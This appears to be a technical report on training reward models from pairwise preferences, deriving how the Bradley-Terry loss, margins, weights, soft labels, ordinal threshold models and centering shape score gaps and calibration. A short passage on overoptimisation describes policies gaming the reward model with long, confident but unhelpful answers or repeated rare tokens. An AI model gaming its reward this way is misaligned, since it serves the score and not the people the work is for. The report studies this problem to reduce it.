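# Techniques for Stabilising and Improving Reward Models Trained on Pairwise Preferences

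## How reward models learn from pairs of answers

A reward model is a neural network that gives an answer to a prompt a single score, meant to represent how much people would like that answer. Developers train it on recorded human preferences, then use its scores to guide the training of a language model, a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They use preferences because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful reply, but most people can look at two replies and pick one. The standard way of training reward models has several known weaknesses, and proposed fixes include preference margins, reward centering and multiple output heads.

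### From two answers to one score

A preference pair consists of two answers to the same prompt, labelled "chosen" for the one somebody preferred and "rejected" for the other. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta collected such pairs for its chat models. Annotators wrote a prompt, picked one of two replies from different variants of the model, and graded their choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better/unsure. Meta gathered about 1.4 million comparisons this way. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) had people rank four to nine answers at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt.

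A reward model starts as an ordinary language model, whose final layer turns its internal representation of a text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers replace that layer with a scalar head, usually a single linear layer with one output. In the common design, as described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), the network reads the prompt and the answer together, and the head converts the representation at the last token into the score. Touvron and colleagues started from checkpoints of the chat model itself, because they reasoned that a reward model whose knowledge differed from the chat model's might favour hallucinations.

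Now there is a gap to bridge, because no annotator ever wrote down a score. The bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every item $i$ has a positive strength $p_i$, and that $i$ beats $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as the exponential of an unrestricted score, $p_i = e^{r_i}$, and dividing top and bottom by $e^{r_i}$ gives

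$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i-r_j),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training then looks for the network weights that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The probability of many independent choices is a product, the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns maximising into minimising. What remains for each pair is the Bradley-Terry loss:

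$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}).$$

By the account in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026), this has become the default objective for reward models that learn from pairs.

Suppose the model gives the chosen answer a score of 1.2 and the rejected answer 0.2. The score gap (chosen minus rejected) is 1, and $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73, so the model predicts that 73% of judges would agree with the annotator. The loss is 0.31. If the annotator had picked the other answer, the gap would be −1 and the loss 1.31. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same results.

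| Score gap | Predicted preference for the chosen answer | Loss | Strength of the push to widen the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

The last column is the size of the loss's slope, which equals one minus the predicted preference. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) likens this to hard-example mining: pairs that the model already separates with confidence contribute almost nothing, and training concentrates on the pairs it finds close. (Pairs in the wrong order get the strongest push of all.)

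Training a reward model on pairs of answers amounts to logistic regression on the difference between their scores. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the assumptions behind this method: preferences are transitive, one number per answer captures them, only the difference between two numbers matters, and comparisons are independent of each other and of who makes them. Real preferences often violate these assumptions.

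### What developers do with the score

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n selection. The policy, which is the language model being improved, writes n answers to a prompt, and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. This involves no further training, and only the ranking of answers to the same prompt matters.

Scores can also be used to filter training data. For Llama 2-Chat, Touvron and colleagues sampled several answers per prompt, kept the highest-scoring one, and fine-tuned the model on the answers they kept. Early versions relied on this method alone. A developer could instead keep every answer that scores above a fixed threshold, but this requires scores from different prompts to share a common zero, which the Bradley-Terry loss does not ensure.

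The third use is reinforcement learning. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more probable, over and over. Left alone, this process can carry the policy a long way from anything the reward model saw in training. So developers usually subtract a penalty for drift:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

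Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $\pi$ the current policy and $\pi_0$ the model it started from. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over answers written by the current policy, of the logarithm of each answer's probability under $\pi$ divided by its probability under $\pi_0$. An answer that has become twenty times as probable contributes about 3 to this average, and $\lambda$ sets how much the divergence counts against the reward. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations still use this KL penalty in 2026.

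Best-of-n sampling also drifts from the original model, though slowly as n grows. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) calculate its KL divergence as $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which gives about 1.8 for 16 samples and only about 10 for 60,000. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, treat this formula as an upper bound on the divergence.

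The KL penalty is popular, but the evidence on how much it helps is mixed. Touvron and colleagues found it useful for stabilising training and for keeping the policy from gaming the reward model. Lambert goes further, writing that a higher penalty reduces the damage at a given distance from the starting model. But in experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty acted like early stopping, and true quality at any given distance was the same with or without it. They warn that this result could depend heavily on training settings. Either way, the penalty doesn't correct the reward model's errors, which is a reason to improve the reward model itself.

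### Where the standard loss falls short

The Bradley-Terry loss does not account for the strength of a preference. When Meta's annotators marked one reply as significantly better and another as negligibly better, the plain loss treated the two judgements identically. The Llama 2 helpfulness model ranked 80.7% of held-out helpfulness pairs correctly where annotators saw a significant difference, but only 54.7% where they saw a negligible one, which is close to chance. Near-ties also tend to affect the weights more than clear cases do, because the model's predicted probabilities for them stay close to 50%.

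Labels are also noisy, but the loss treats every label as certainly correct. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If every labeller had the same chance of picking the better answer on every pair, that agreement rate would imply about one mistaken label in six. That assumption is surely false, but the estimate gives a sense of the scale.

Another weakness is that training leaves a prompt-specific offset undetermined. Adding a constant to all scores for a prompt changes no score gap, so, as Eisenstein and colleagues point out, reward models that differ only in these constants have the same loss. A long-standing partial fix is to shift all scores by the same amount. Ouyang and colleagues chose the shift so that human-written demonstrations averaged zero, and Gao and colleagues did the same with the starting policy's answers. But this leaves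 the differences between prompts unchanged. *PerSPL* (2026), a study of personalised reward models, treats this as a problem of cross-prompt ordering, since a model can rank both answers correctly within every pair and still score a rejected answer to one prompt above a chosen answer to another.

Scores can also grow without limit because, as the table above shows, widening the gap always lowers the loss but never brings it to zero. Conflicting labels would prevent this. If 73 of 100 judges preferred the same answer, for example, the average loss would be lowest at a gap of about 1. When each pair has only one label, the loss on that pair has no minimum, so only early stopping or the limits of the network keep the scores from growing.

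The most serious problem is overoptimisation, in which a policy trained to maximise the reward model's score keeps raising it while true quality stalls or falls. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Lambert's examples include long, confident-sounding answers that help nobody, and the repetition of rare tokens that happen to score well. He distinguishes overoptimisation from overfitting, in which a model does worse on new examples of the same task. An overoptimised policy still scores higher on new prompts, but the score is an imperfect measure of quality.

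Gao and colleagues give a toy example in which the score equals true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores 2 above average is then on average only 1 above average in quality, because selecting for high scores also selects for favourable noise. Quality still rises with the score in this example, but more slowly. For quality to fall, something else is needed, such as errors that grow as the policy produces answers less like those the reward model was trained on. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, connect the problem to the amount of preference data. In their idealised model, the drift that a dataset can support grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so doubling the data adds only 0.69 of KL divergence.

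### Two words that cause confusion

Papers in this area claim that a technique makes reward models more stable, or better, and both words cover several things.

"Stable" can mean that a reward model makes the same judgements when retrained with a different random seed. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models per task and model size, varying the seeds for pretraining and fine-tuning. On their two human-preference tasks, the standard deviation of accuracy was less than one percentage point. But two models with different pretraining seeds disagreed more than half the time when choosing the best of 16 answers. Reward models with similar test accuracy can therefore behave quite differently in use. "Stable" can also mean that scores stay within a modest range around a fixed zero, or that the policy trains without sudden swings or collapse. Touvron and colleagues sought this last kind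 of stability when they rescaled the reward scores before reinforcement learning, partly to keep them in balance with the KL penalty.

Whether one reward model is better than another depends on the measure. The usual one is held-out accuracy, the share of unseen preference pairs in which the chosen answer gets the higher score. Calibration also tests the predicted probabilities. Among pairs where the model gives one answer a 0.73 probability of being preferred, that answer should be preferred about 73% of the time. The measure that ultimately matters is the quality of the policy trained with the reward model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory text on deep learning, recommends all three and warns against reading the raw score as an absolute measure of value.

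Doubling every score changes some of these measures but not others. Accuracy stays the same, and best-of-n picks the same answers. But for a pair whose scores originally differed by 1, the predicted preference rises from 0.73 to 0.88, so calibration changes, for better or worse. Reinforcement learning with the same $\lambda$ also behaves as though the KL penalty had been halved. A technique that changes the scale of the scores can therefore change the policy without making the reward model any more accurate. This is also why Touvron and colleagues' claim that a more accurate reward model translates directly into a better chat model depends so heavily on its qualification, "other things being equal".

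### The techniques, and how to test them

A margin is an amount subtracted from the score gap inside the loss, so the model must separate the two answers' scores further. The margin is typically larger when the annotator's preference was stronger. Centering adds a penalty on the squared sum of a pair's two scores, which pulls their average towards zero and so fixes the offset. Multiple heads are several scoring layers on one shared network, which either predict the same preference several times or score separate qualities. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025), for example, combines a Bradley-Terry head with scores for several objectives.

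Five kinds of evidence can help show whether these techniques work. One is mathematical derivation, which can show what a modified loss rewards and where its minimum lies, given its assumptions, but not whether the effect is large enough to notice in a real network.

Accuracy on held-out pairs is easy to measure and compare, but noisy labels limit how high it can go. The InstructGPT reward models reached 72.4% accuracy when predicting the preferences of labellers from their training set, about the rate at which those labellers agreed with each other. The test pairs also usually resemble the training pairs far more than they resemble the output of a heavily optimised policy.

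Simulations avoid that problem by replacing the human judge with a reference reward, a larger reward model that the experimenters treat as the truth. For example, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to label data for reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The experimenters can then measure "true" quality at every stage and observe overoptimisation as it happens. However, the reference reward is also a neural network, and a smaller network may learn its scoring patterns more easily than a person's.

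The most direct test of whether a modified reward model is better is to train a policy against it and have people or an independent model judge the results. This is expensive, and a change in the scale of the scores can look like an improvement unless the experimenters retune the KL penalty for each version.

Finally, published recipes show which techniques a team kept in a complete system. This is evidence that a technique is practical, but weak evidence that it helped, because a recipe changes many things at once. Lambert observes that many methods for restraining optimisation appear in one generation of models and disappear in the next.

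## What derivations show about margins, weights and soft labels

The plain Bradley-Terry loss ignores the strength of a preference, and developers have four common ways to include it when training a reward model. All four work on a single number per pair, the score gap $d$, so calculus can show before any training which pairs gain influence, how wide a gap training aims for, and whether a gap still translates into a probability. Derivations without a named source are original to this report.

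### Four ways to use the strength of a preference

Meta's method for Llama 2 subtracts a margin $m$ from the gap inside the sigmoid:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{soft margin}} = -\log\sigma(d-m).$$

Meta tried margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for its four grades of preference, from strongest to weakest, and also tried margins a third as large.

The hinge loss comes from support vector machines, an older method for separating two classes of data:

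$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{hinge}} = \max(0,\; m-d).$$

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, tried it on reward models, along with several other losses meant to widen the gap.

A weighted loss leaves the gap alone and multiplies the whole loss by a number $w$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{weighted}} = -w\log\sigma(d).$$

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin et al., 2024) introduced this version, with weights of 3, 2 and 1 for "much better", "better" and "slightly better". The paper compares it to repeated sampling, because a pair with weight 3 adds as much to the total loss as three copies of that pair. The paper also describes it as moving the margin term outside the log-sigmoid. This describes the formula accurately, but the resulting loss has quite different properties from a loss with a margin.

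Soft labels replace the certain win for the chosen answer with a target probability $p$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{soft label}} = -p\log\sigma(d)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-d).$$

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 as example targets for four grades. *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2024) instead calculates the target from separate quality ratings of the two answers. If the ratings differ by $q$, the target is $\sigma(\gamma q)$, with the constant $\gamma$ tuned on validation data. In the paper's illustration, a difference of 9 points on a ten-point scale gives a target of 0.95, and a difference of 3 gives 0.7.

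Label smoothing is the special case in which every pair has the same target, say 0.9. It guards against overconfidence in general but contains no information about the strength of any particular preference.

### Which loss sets a minimum gap

It is natural to read the soft margin as a minimum: the chosen answer must beat the rejected one by at least $m$. Wang and colleagues read it this way when they contrast it with their weighted loss. But the formula does something else, as its slope shows. The plain loss widens the gap with a strength of $1-\sigma(d)$, which equals $\sigma(-d)$. Replacing $d$ with $d-m$ gives

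$$-\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{soft margin}}}{\partial d} = \sigma(m-d).$$

At a gap of 1, the strength of the push to widen the gap is 0.27 with no margin, 0.50 with a margin of 1, and 0.88 with a margin of 3. For any margin $m$, the push is 0.50 when the gap equals $m$. It falls to 0.12 when the gap exceeds $m$ by 2 and to 0.007 when the gap exceeds it by 5, but it never reaches zero. The margin therefore shifts the whole curve to the right, and training continues to widen gaps that already exceed $m$.

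The hinge loss is the one that sets a minimum gap, $m$. Its gradient with respect to the gap has magnitude 1 below $m$ and 0 above it. The loss penalises gaps smaller than $m$ but doesn't guarantee that training will remove them, since a network that cannot satisfy every pair will leave some below $m$.

A soft label instead sets a target probability $p$ for the preference. Its push on the gap $d$ is $p-\sigma(d)$, which turns negative once the predicted preference exceeds $p$, so training narrows a gap that has grown too wide. The push is zero at $d=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, so the four example targets above correspond to gaps of 2.94, 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62. In Kim and colleagues' version, the target gap is $\gamma q$, which is proportional to the difference in ratings. They also point out that an ordinary label amounts to a target probability of 1, which the model can match only with an infinite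 gap.

Another way to see what soft labels do is to use the identity $\log\sigma(-d)=\log\sigma(d)-d$, which turns the soft-label loss into

$$-\log\sigma(d)+(1-p)\,d.$$

The soft-label loss is the plain loss plus a small penalty for each unit of the reward gap. With a target of 0.95, the penalty is 0.05 per unit. This has little effect on a pair in the wrong order, where the plain loss has a slope close to 1. As the gap grows, though, the plain loss flattens out and its slope eventually falls below that of the penalty.

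The table below compares the push for the strongest preference grade, using a margin of 3, a weight of 3 and a target of 0.95.

| Score gap | Plain loss | Soft margin | Hinge | Weighted loss | Soft label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1 | 2.86 | 0.90 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 1 | 2.19 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.05 | −0.03 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.007 | −0.05 |

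These slopes shed a different light on an argument that Wang and colleagues make for weights over margins. They compare loss values. For a strong preference that the model has in the right order with a gap of 1, the soft margin gives a loss of 2.13 and the weighted loss only 0.94. They worry that such a high loss on a correct prediction could lead the model to optimise away from it. But gradient descent follows the slope of the loss and ignores its height. At that point the two slopes are nearly the same, 0.88 and 0.81, and both widen the gap in the right direction. (There could still be indirect harm, because an update that helps one pair can disturb others that depend on the same network weights. But this would apply to both losses about equally.)

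The weighted loss and the soft margin differ at the two ends of the table. When the model gets a strong preference badly wrong, the weighted loss produces a gradient almost three times as large as the soft margin does. When the pair is already well separated, the soft margin produces the larger gradient, by a factor of about five. Wang and colleagues' broader point that weights concentrate on drastic mistakes therefore still holds.

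Whether weighting helps depends on the labels. Wang and colleagues expect it to reduce the influence of annotation errors, because annotators make more errors on slight preferences than on strong ones. This seems plausible, but when an annotator marks a strong preference for the wrong response and the model ranks the pair correctly, the weighted loss pushes the model towards the error with a gradient of up to 3. The gradient is at most 1 with the soft margin and at most $p$ with the soft label.

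### How a margin acts as a weight

Margins and weights look like different tools, but for well-separated pairs a margin is almost exactly a weight. Dividing the push with a margin by the push without one gives

$$\frac{\sigma(m-d)}{\sigma(-d)} = \frac{1+e^{d}}{1+e^{d-m}}.$$

When the gap is large, the 1s in the numerator and denominator become negligible and the ratio approaches $e^m$. Compared with having no margin, a margin of 3 then makes a pair count about 20 times as much, a margin of 2 about 7.4 times, and a margin of 1 about 2.7 times. In this range, Meta's margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 produce a far steeper scale than Wang and colleagues' weights of 3, 2 and 1. A weight of 3 corresponds to a margin of only $\log 3$, or about 1.1.

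The factor of 20 is an upper limit. With a margin of 3, the ratio is 1.05 at a gap of −3, 1.9 at a gap of 0, 3.3 at a gap of 1, 10.5 at a gap of 3 and about 19 at a gap of 6. Developers often train reward models for a single pass over noisy data, so the gap for many pairs may stay near zero. For those pairs, even the largest of Meta's margins roughly doubles or triples the gradient.

A simplified picture of training shows where the margin ends up. Suppose each pair's gap could change independently of the others, at a speed equal to the push. Once the gap is large, that speed is about $e^{m-d}$, and solving the equation gives

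$$\frac{\mathrm{d}d}{\mathrm{d}t}=e^{m-d} \quad\Rightarrow\quad d \approx m+\log t,$$

where $t$ is the amount of training. After the same long training, a pair with a margin of 3 has a gap 3 points wider than a pair with no margin. The same calculation for a weighted loss gives $d\approx\log w+\log t$, so a weight of 3 adds 1.1 points. Real pairs share one network and do not move independently. Still, the calculation suggests what a margin does in place of setting a minimum: it sets how much further apart the answers in one pair end up than the answers in another.

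It isn't obvious that clear preferences deserve the extra influence. The case for it is that their labels are more reliable. The case against is that the network may already find them easy, perhaps for the wrong reasons. Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Lightning*, met this problem with a reward model for generated video. Their data included 12,000 pairs of a real video and a generated one, with the real one always preferred, alongside much closer pairs from a single video generator. They found that a loss that keeps widening the gap on the obvious pairs leads the model to rely on superficial artefacts that tell real footage from synthetic, and to lose sensitivity to finer differences. So they put a ceiling on the obvious pairs:

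$$-\log\sigma(\min(d,\mu)),$$

where $\mu$ is a running average of the gaps on the close pairs. When an obvious pair's gap passes $\mu$, its push drops to zero. This is almost the reverse of a margin that grows with the strength of the preference.

Focal loss, which Liu and colleagues also tried, has a similar effect without using human grades. It multiplies the plain loss by $(1-\sigma(d))^{\gamma}$, where $\gamma$ here is a chosen exponent, so a pair loses influence as the model becomes more confident about it. A developer who adds a large margin for clear preferences and one who adds focal loss make opposite assumptions about which pairs the model can still learn from. Which assumption is right depends on how reliable the labels are and what the network has already learned, so it cannot be determined from the derivations.

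### What margins do to predicted probabilities

For a given pair, the plain loss is lowest when the predicted preference equals the share $p$ of annotators who prefer answer A to answer B, so the best gap is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. For $p=0.75$ this gap is 1.10, which the sigmoid turns back into 0.75. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses the same result, up to a constant factor, for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

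A margin breaks this link. Let $d$ be A's score minus B's, and suppose that the same margin applies whichever answer an annotator picks. The average loss is

$$-p\log\sigma(d-m)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-d-m).$$

At the minimum, the pushes from the two groups of annotators balance:

$$p\,\sigma(m-d)=(1-p)\,\sigma(m+d).$$

Writing $x=e^{d}$ and $M=e^{m}$ turns this into a quadratic equation,

$$(1-p)x^2-(2p-1)Mx-p=0.$$

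For $p=0.75$, the positive solution is $x=M+\sqrt{M^2+3}$. The best gap is 1.10 with no margin (where $x=3$), 1.78 with a margin of 1, and 3.70 with a margin of 3. Applying the sigmoid to the last two gaps in the usual way gives estimates that 86% and 98% of annotators prefer A, although the true share is 75%.

| True share preferring A | Best gap, no margin | Best gap, m = 1 (implied share) | Best gap, m = 3 (implied share) |
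|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.37 (59%) | 1.55 (83%) |
| 75% | 1.10 | 1.78 (86%) | 3.70 (98%) |
| 90% | 2.20 | 3.10 (96%) | 5.08 (99%) |

The first row is probably the most troubling, because a margin of 3 makes a near-tie look like a strong majority. The ranking doesn't change, however, since an exact tie still gives a gap of 0 and the more popular answer always gets the higher score. So in this idealised setting, the margin harms calibration but not accuracy. Meta's test scores seem consistent with these wider gaps. The margin pushed the scores towards two extremes, and the larger set of margins pushed them further.

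If every pair had the same known margin, a developer could undo the distortion by solving the balance equation for $p$:

$$p=\frac{\sigma(m+d)}{\sigma(m+d)+\sigma(m-d)}.$$

This correction isn't available with graded margins, because a new pair has no human grade to determine which margin goes into the formula. The developer would have to recalibrate the scores on held-out comparisons instead.

A weight $w$ avoids this problem if it is the same whether A or B wins, because it then multiplies both terms of the average loss and cancels when the slope is set to zero. The best gap stays at 1.10 whether the weight is 3 or 300. But when one network cannot fit all the pairs, it will fit the heavily weighted ones more closely.

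Real weights probably fail the condition to some degree, because an answer that wins more often also tends to win by more. Suppose the 75% who prefer A find it much better, with a weight of 3, and the 25% who prefer B find it slightly better, with a weight of 1. The weighted vote is then 9 to 1, so the best gap rises to 2.20 and the model predicts a preference of 90%. A developer who thinks strong opinions should count for more might want this, but the output is no longer the probability that a random annotator prefers A.

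The hinge loss distorts probabilities the most. For a gap $d$ between $-m$ and $m$, the average loss is $m-(2p-1)d$, which falls steadily as $d$ grows if more than half of the annotators prefer A ($p > 1/2$). Beyond $m$, the average loss rises again because the annotators who prefer B still contribute to it. The average loss is therefore lowest at a gap of exactly $m$ whether the majority is 55% or 95%, so the best gap doesn't reflect the size of the majority.

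Applying soft labels to individual votes causes the opposite error, a reward gap that is too small. With label smoothing at 0.9, the 75% of annotators who prefer A each contribute a target of 0.9 for A, and the other 25% each contribute 0.1. The average target is 0.70, so the best gap shrinks from 1.10 to 0.85. Disagreement among annotators already moves the prediction towards 50%, and smoothing moves it further. However, if a dataset keeps only the majority's choice, the plain loss treats a 75% majority as unanimous, and a soft label of 0.75 restores the missing vote share.

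### Constant margins and margins that vary

Some developers set one margin for every pair. Such a margin can change how training proceeds, but it contains no information about which preferences were strong. For the hinge loss, a larger scale of scores can absorb it completely, because

$$\max(0,\;m-d)=m\cdot\max\!\left(0,\;1-\frac{d}{m}\right).$$

Training with a margin of 3 is the same as training with a margin of 1 on scores a third as large, apart from a constant factor on the loss. Tripling the scalar head's weights triples every score and leaves the ranking of answers unchanged. Similarly, in the temperature version of the Bradley-Terry loss that Liu and colleagues tested, $-\log\sigma(d/T)$, dividing every gap $d$ by a constant $T$ only changes the scale of the scores.

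For the soft margin, the absorption is approximate. Once the gaps are large, the loss on every pair is close to $e^m$ times the plain loss, so a constant margin resembles a higher learning rate. Optimisers such as Adam largely cancel this increase because they rescale their steps by the recent size of the gradient. At small gaps, the margin changes how strongly the loss pushes on different pairs. With a margin of 3, pairs at gaps of −1 and 1 get pushes of 0.98 and 0.88, compared with 0.73 and 0.27 under the plain loss. A large constant margin therefore treats all pairs nearly alike until the scores have grown to match it, whereas the plain loss concentrates on pairs in the wrong order. If early stopping keeps the scores small, this can last throughout training. A constant margin is perhaps best treated as another training setting, whose effect depends on the scale of the scores.

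When margins vary between pairs, no single change of scale can absorb them all. If one pair has a margin of 3 and another has none, the first pair's gap ends up 3 points wider in the simplified training above. *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) argues for such margins on the grounds that the plain loss treats all preference pairs uniformly, however much their answers differ in quality. More precisely, the plain loss distinguishes between pairs only by the model's current scores.

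The size of the steps between grades is still a judgement call, and both Meta's margins and the example soft labels came from intuition about what the grade names mean. Meta's larger margins imply that the reward gap should be 3 points wider for a "significantly better" pair than for a "negligibly better" one, which makes the odds of winning about 20 times as high. The example soft labels of 0.95 and 0.65 imply a factor of about 10.

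### Learning the thresholds from ties and grades

Afsharrad and colleagues object to soft margins, weights and soft labels because developers must choose the numbers by hand and none of the three methods starts from a model of how people assign grades. Statisticians have such models, which treat a grade as a report of which interval the score gap falls into, and they can estimate the interval boundaries from data.

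The simplest case has three outcomes: a win, a loss and a tie. In a model that Rao and Kupper proposed in 1967, a judge who perceives a difference smaller than some threshold $\alpha$ declares a tie. Chen and colleagues write its probabilities in terms of the gap:

$$P(\text{A wins})=\sigma(d-\alpha),\qquad P(\text{B wins})=\sigma(-d-\alpha),$$

with the remaining probability going to ties. A threshold of 0 makes ties impossible and, as *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) notes, brings back the Bradley-Terry model. Chen and colleagues chose a threshold of $\log 3$, about 1.10, so that equally good answers tie half the time and each wins a quarter of the time.

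The probability of a win is the soft margin with $\alpha$ in place of $m$. The soft-margin loss is therefore the Rao-Kupper loss for wins, with the ties left out. But the ties matter, because they hold the scores in place. The push from a tied pair is

$$\sigma(\alpha-d)-\sigma(\alpha+d),$$

which is negative when A is ahead and positive when B is ahead, so it always pulls the gap towards zero.

Discarding ties can inflate the estimated gap between two answers. With a true gap of 1 and a threshold of 1, 50% of judgements are wins for A, 12% are wins for B and 38% are ties. If a developer discards the ties, A wins 81% of the remaining judgements. Training with the plain loss then gives an estimated gap of 1.43, and training with the soft margin gives 2.21. Discarding ties is common. Wang and colleagues gave their annotators no option to call two valid answers equally good, and excluded the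 22% of samples whose averaged preference rounded to zero. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024), which applies a Bradley-Terry model with ties to preference learning, suggests that human-labelled data with recorded ties could make such models considerably more effective.

Davidson's model from 1970 handles ties differently:

$$P(\text{A wins})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}+2\nu e^{-d/2}},\qquad P(\text{tie})=2\nu e^{-d/2}\,P(\text{A wins}),$$

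where $\nu$ controls how common ties are. Here A's wins and B's wins always stand in the ratio $e^{d}$ to 1. Given that somebody won, the probability that it was A is still $\sigma(d)$, so discarding the ties does not bias the gap. The Rao-Kupper model lacks this property, as *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) points out, because its threshold affects both whether there is a winner and which answer wins. Whether it is safe to drop ties thus depends on why judges declare them. A cruder approach counts each tie as half a win and half a loss, which is a soft label of 0.5.

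Graded preferences need more thresholds. Afsharrad and colleagues use a standard statistical model called ordered logit. With three grades in each direction and a neutral middle, it has six thresholds, $\zeta_{-3}<\zeta_{-2}<\zeta_{-1}<\zeta_{1}<\zeta_{2}<\zeta_{3}$, which divide the possible gaps into seven intervals. The probability of a grade whose interval runs from $a$ to $b$ is

$$P(\text{grade})=\sigma(b-d)-\sigma(a-d),$$

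and the loss is minus the logarithm of this probability. Suppose that the positive thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 3, and the negative ones mirror them. A pair with a gap of 1 then has a 24% chance of "slightly better", 26% of "better" and 12% of "much better". The neutral grade has 20%, and the remaining 18% goes to grades that favour the other answer.

Differentiating this loss shows how it relates to a margin. The push on the gap is

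$$\sigma(a-d)+\sigma(b-d)-1,$$

which is zero at the midpoint of the interval. For the top grade, $b$ is infinite and the push becomes $\sigma(a-d)$, exactly the soft margin with $m=a$. So the soft margin is the right loss for "much better" under this model, provided that $m$ equals the threshold for that grade. For the lower grades, the model has an upper boundary that the soft margin lacks. Take a "slightly better" pair whose gap has grown to 4. With the thresholds above, the ordinal loss pulls the gap back with a force of 0.89, while a soft margin of 1 still pushes it wider with a force of 0.05.

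Afsharrad and colleagues also give an all-threshold loss, which sums one soft-margin term per threshold. Thresholds below the annotator's grade push the gap up and those above it push the gap down, so the penalty grows with the number of thresholds by which the model misses.

In both versions, gradient descent adjusts the thresholds together with the network, so nobody has to decide in advance how far apart "better" and "much better" should be. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if every training pair already falls into its correct interval, multiplying all scores and thresholds by the same number above 1 always lowers the loss. To stop the scores and thresholds from growing indefinitely, they add a penalty on the squared size of the thresholds, but somebody must still set its strength. The learned thresholds are therefore meaningful only relative to the scale of the scores.

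A developer must also decide whether the thresholds for the two directions should mirror each other. They should if swapping the two answers only reverses the grade. Afsharrad and colleagues suggest that psychological biases, such as a greater reluctance to praise than to criticise, might break this symmetry. The order of the answers on the screen could also break it. In Wang and colleagues' data, annotators preferred the second answer in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%, though the second answers may have come from stronger models more often. Using separate thresholds could keep such a bias out of the scores.

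*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) places the ordered ratings on single answers, where the previous models place them on comparisons. The model gives each answer a probability distribution over a finite set of ratings, and the predicted preference is the probability that a rating drawn for the chosen answer exceeds one drawn for the rejected answer:

$$P=\sum_{s}p_{\text{chosen}}(s)\sum_{s'<s}p_{\text{rejected}}(s').$$

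Equal ratings do not count as a win. For example, if both answers were spread evenly over ten ratings, they would tie 10% of the time and $P$ would be 0.45, so the formula includes something like a small margin. The paper shows that training on preferences alone drives the chosen answer towards the top rating and the rejected one towards the bottom, even when the preference is slight. To link the ratings to quality, the method adds labels of "good", "normal" or "bad" for individual answers, which concentrate each distribution in the matching part of the scale.

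## What derivations show about centering and score size

Margins, weights and soft labels all act on the score gap, so none of them determines the zero point of the scores. A soft margin or a weight also lets the scores grow for as long as training continues. Centering fixes the zero point, and other penalties limit the growth. Papers sometimes treat centering and these penalties as one technique, although they act on different quantities.

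### Why the zero point is free

Take a reward model $r$ and add a constant $C(x)$ to its scores. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt, but it is the same for every answer to a given prompt. The new score gap is

$$[r(x,y_{\text{chosen}})+C(x)]-[r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})+C(x)] = r(x,y_{\text{chosen}})-r(x,y_{\text{rejected}}).$$

The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the gap between the two scores in a pair, so adding the same constant to both scores does not change it. The same proof applies to the soft margin, the hinge loss, weights, soft labels and the ordinal losses.

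Training does not push the offset in any particular direction. The slope of the loss is $-\sigma(-d)$ with respect to the chosen answer's score and $+\sigma(-d)$ with respect to the rejected answer's, where $d$ is the chosen score minus the rejected score. If the two scores could move independently of everything else, gradient descent would raise one by exactly as much as it lowered the other. Their average would then keep its initial value, which depends on the random initial weights of the scalar head. In a real network, pairs share weights, so an update for one pair moves the scores of others and the average drifts. Two reward models trained on the same data with different seeds can therefore end up with different offsets for the same prompt.

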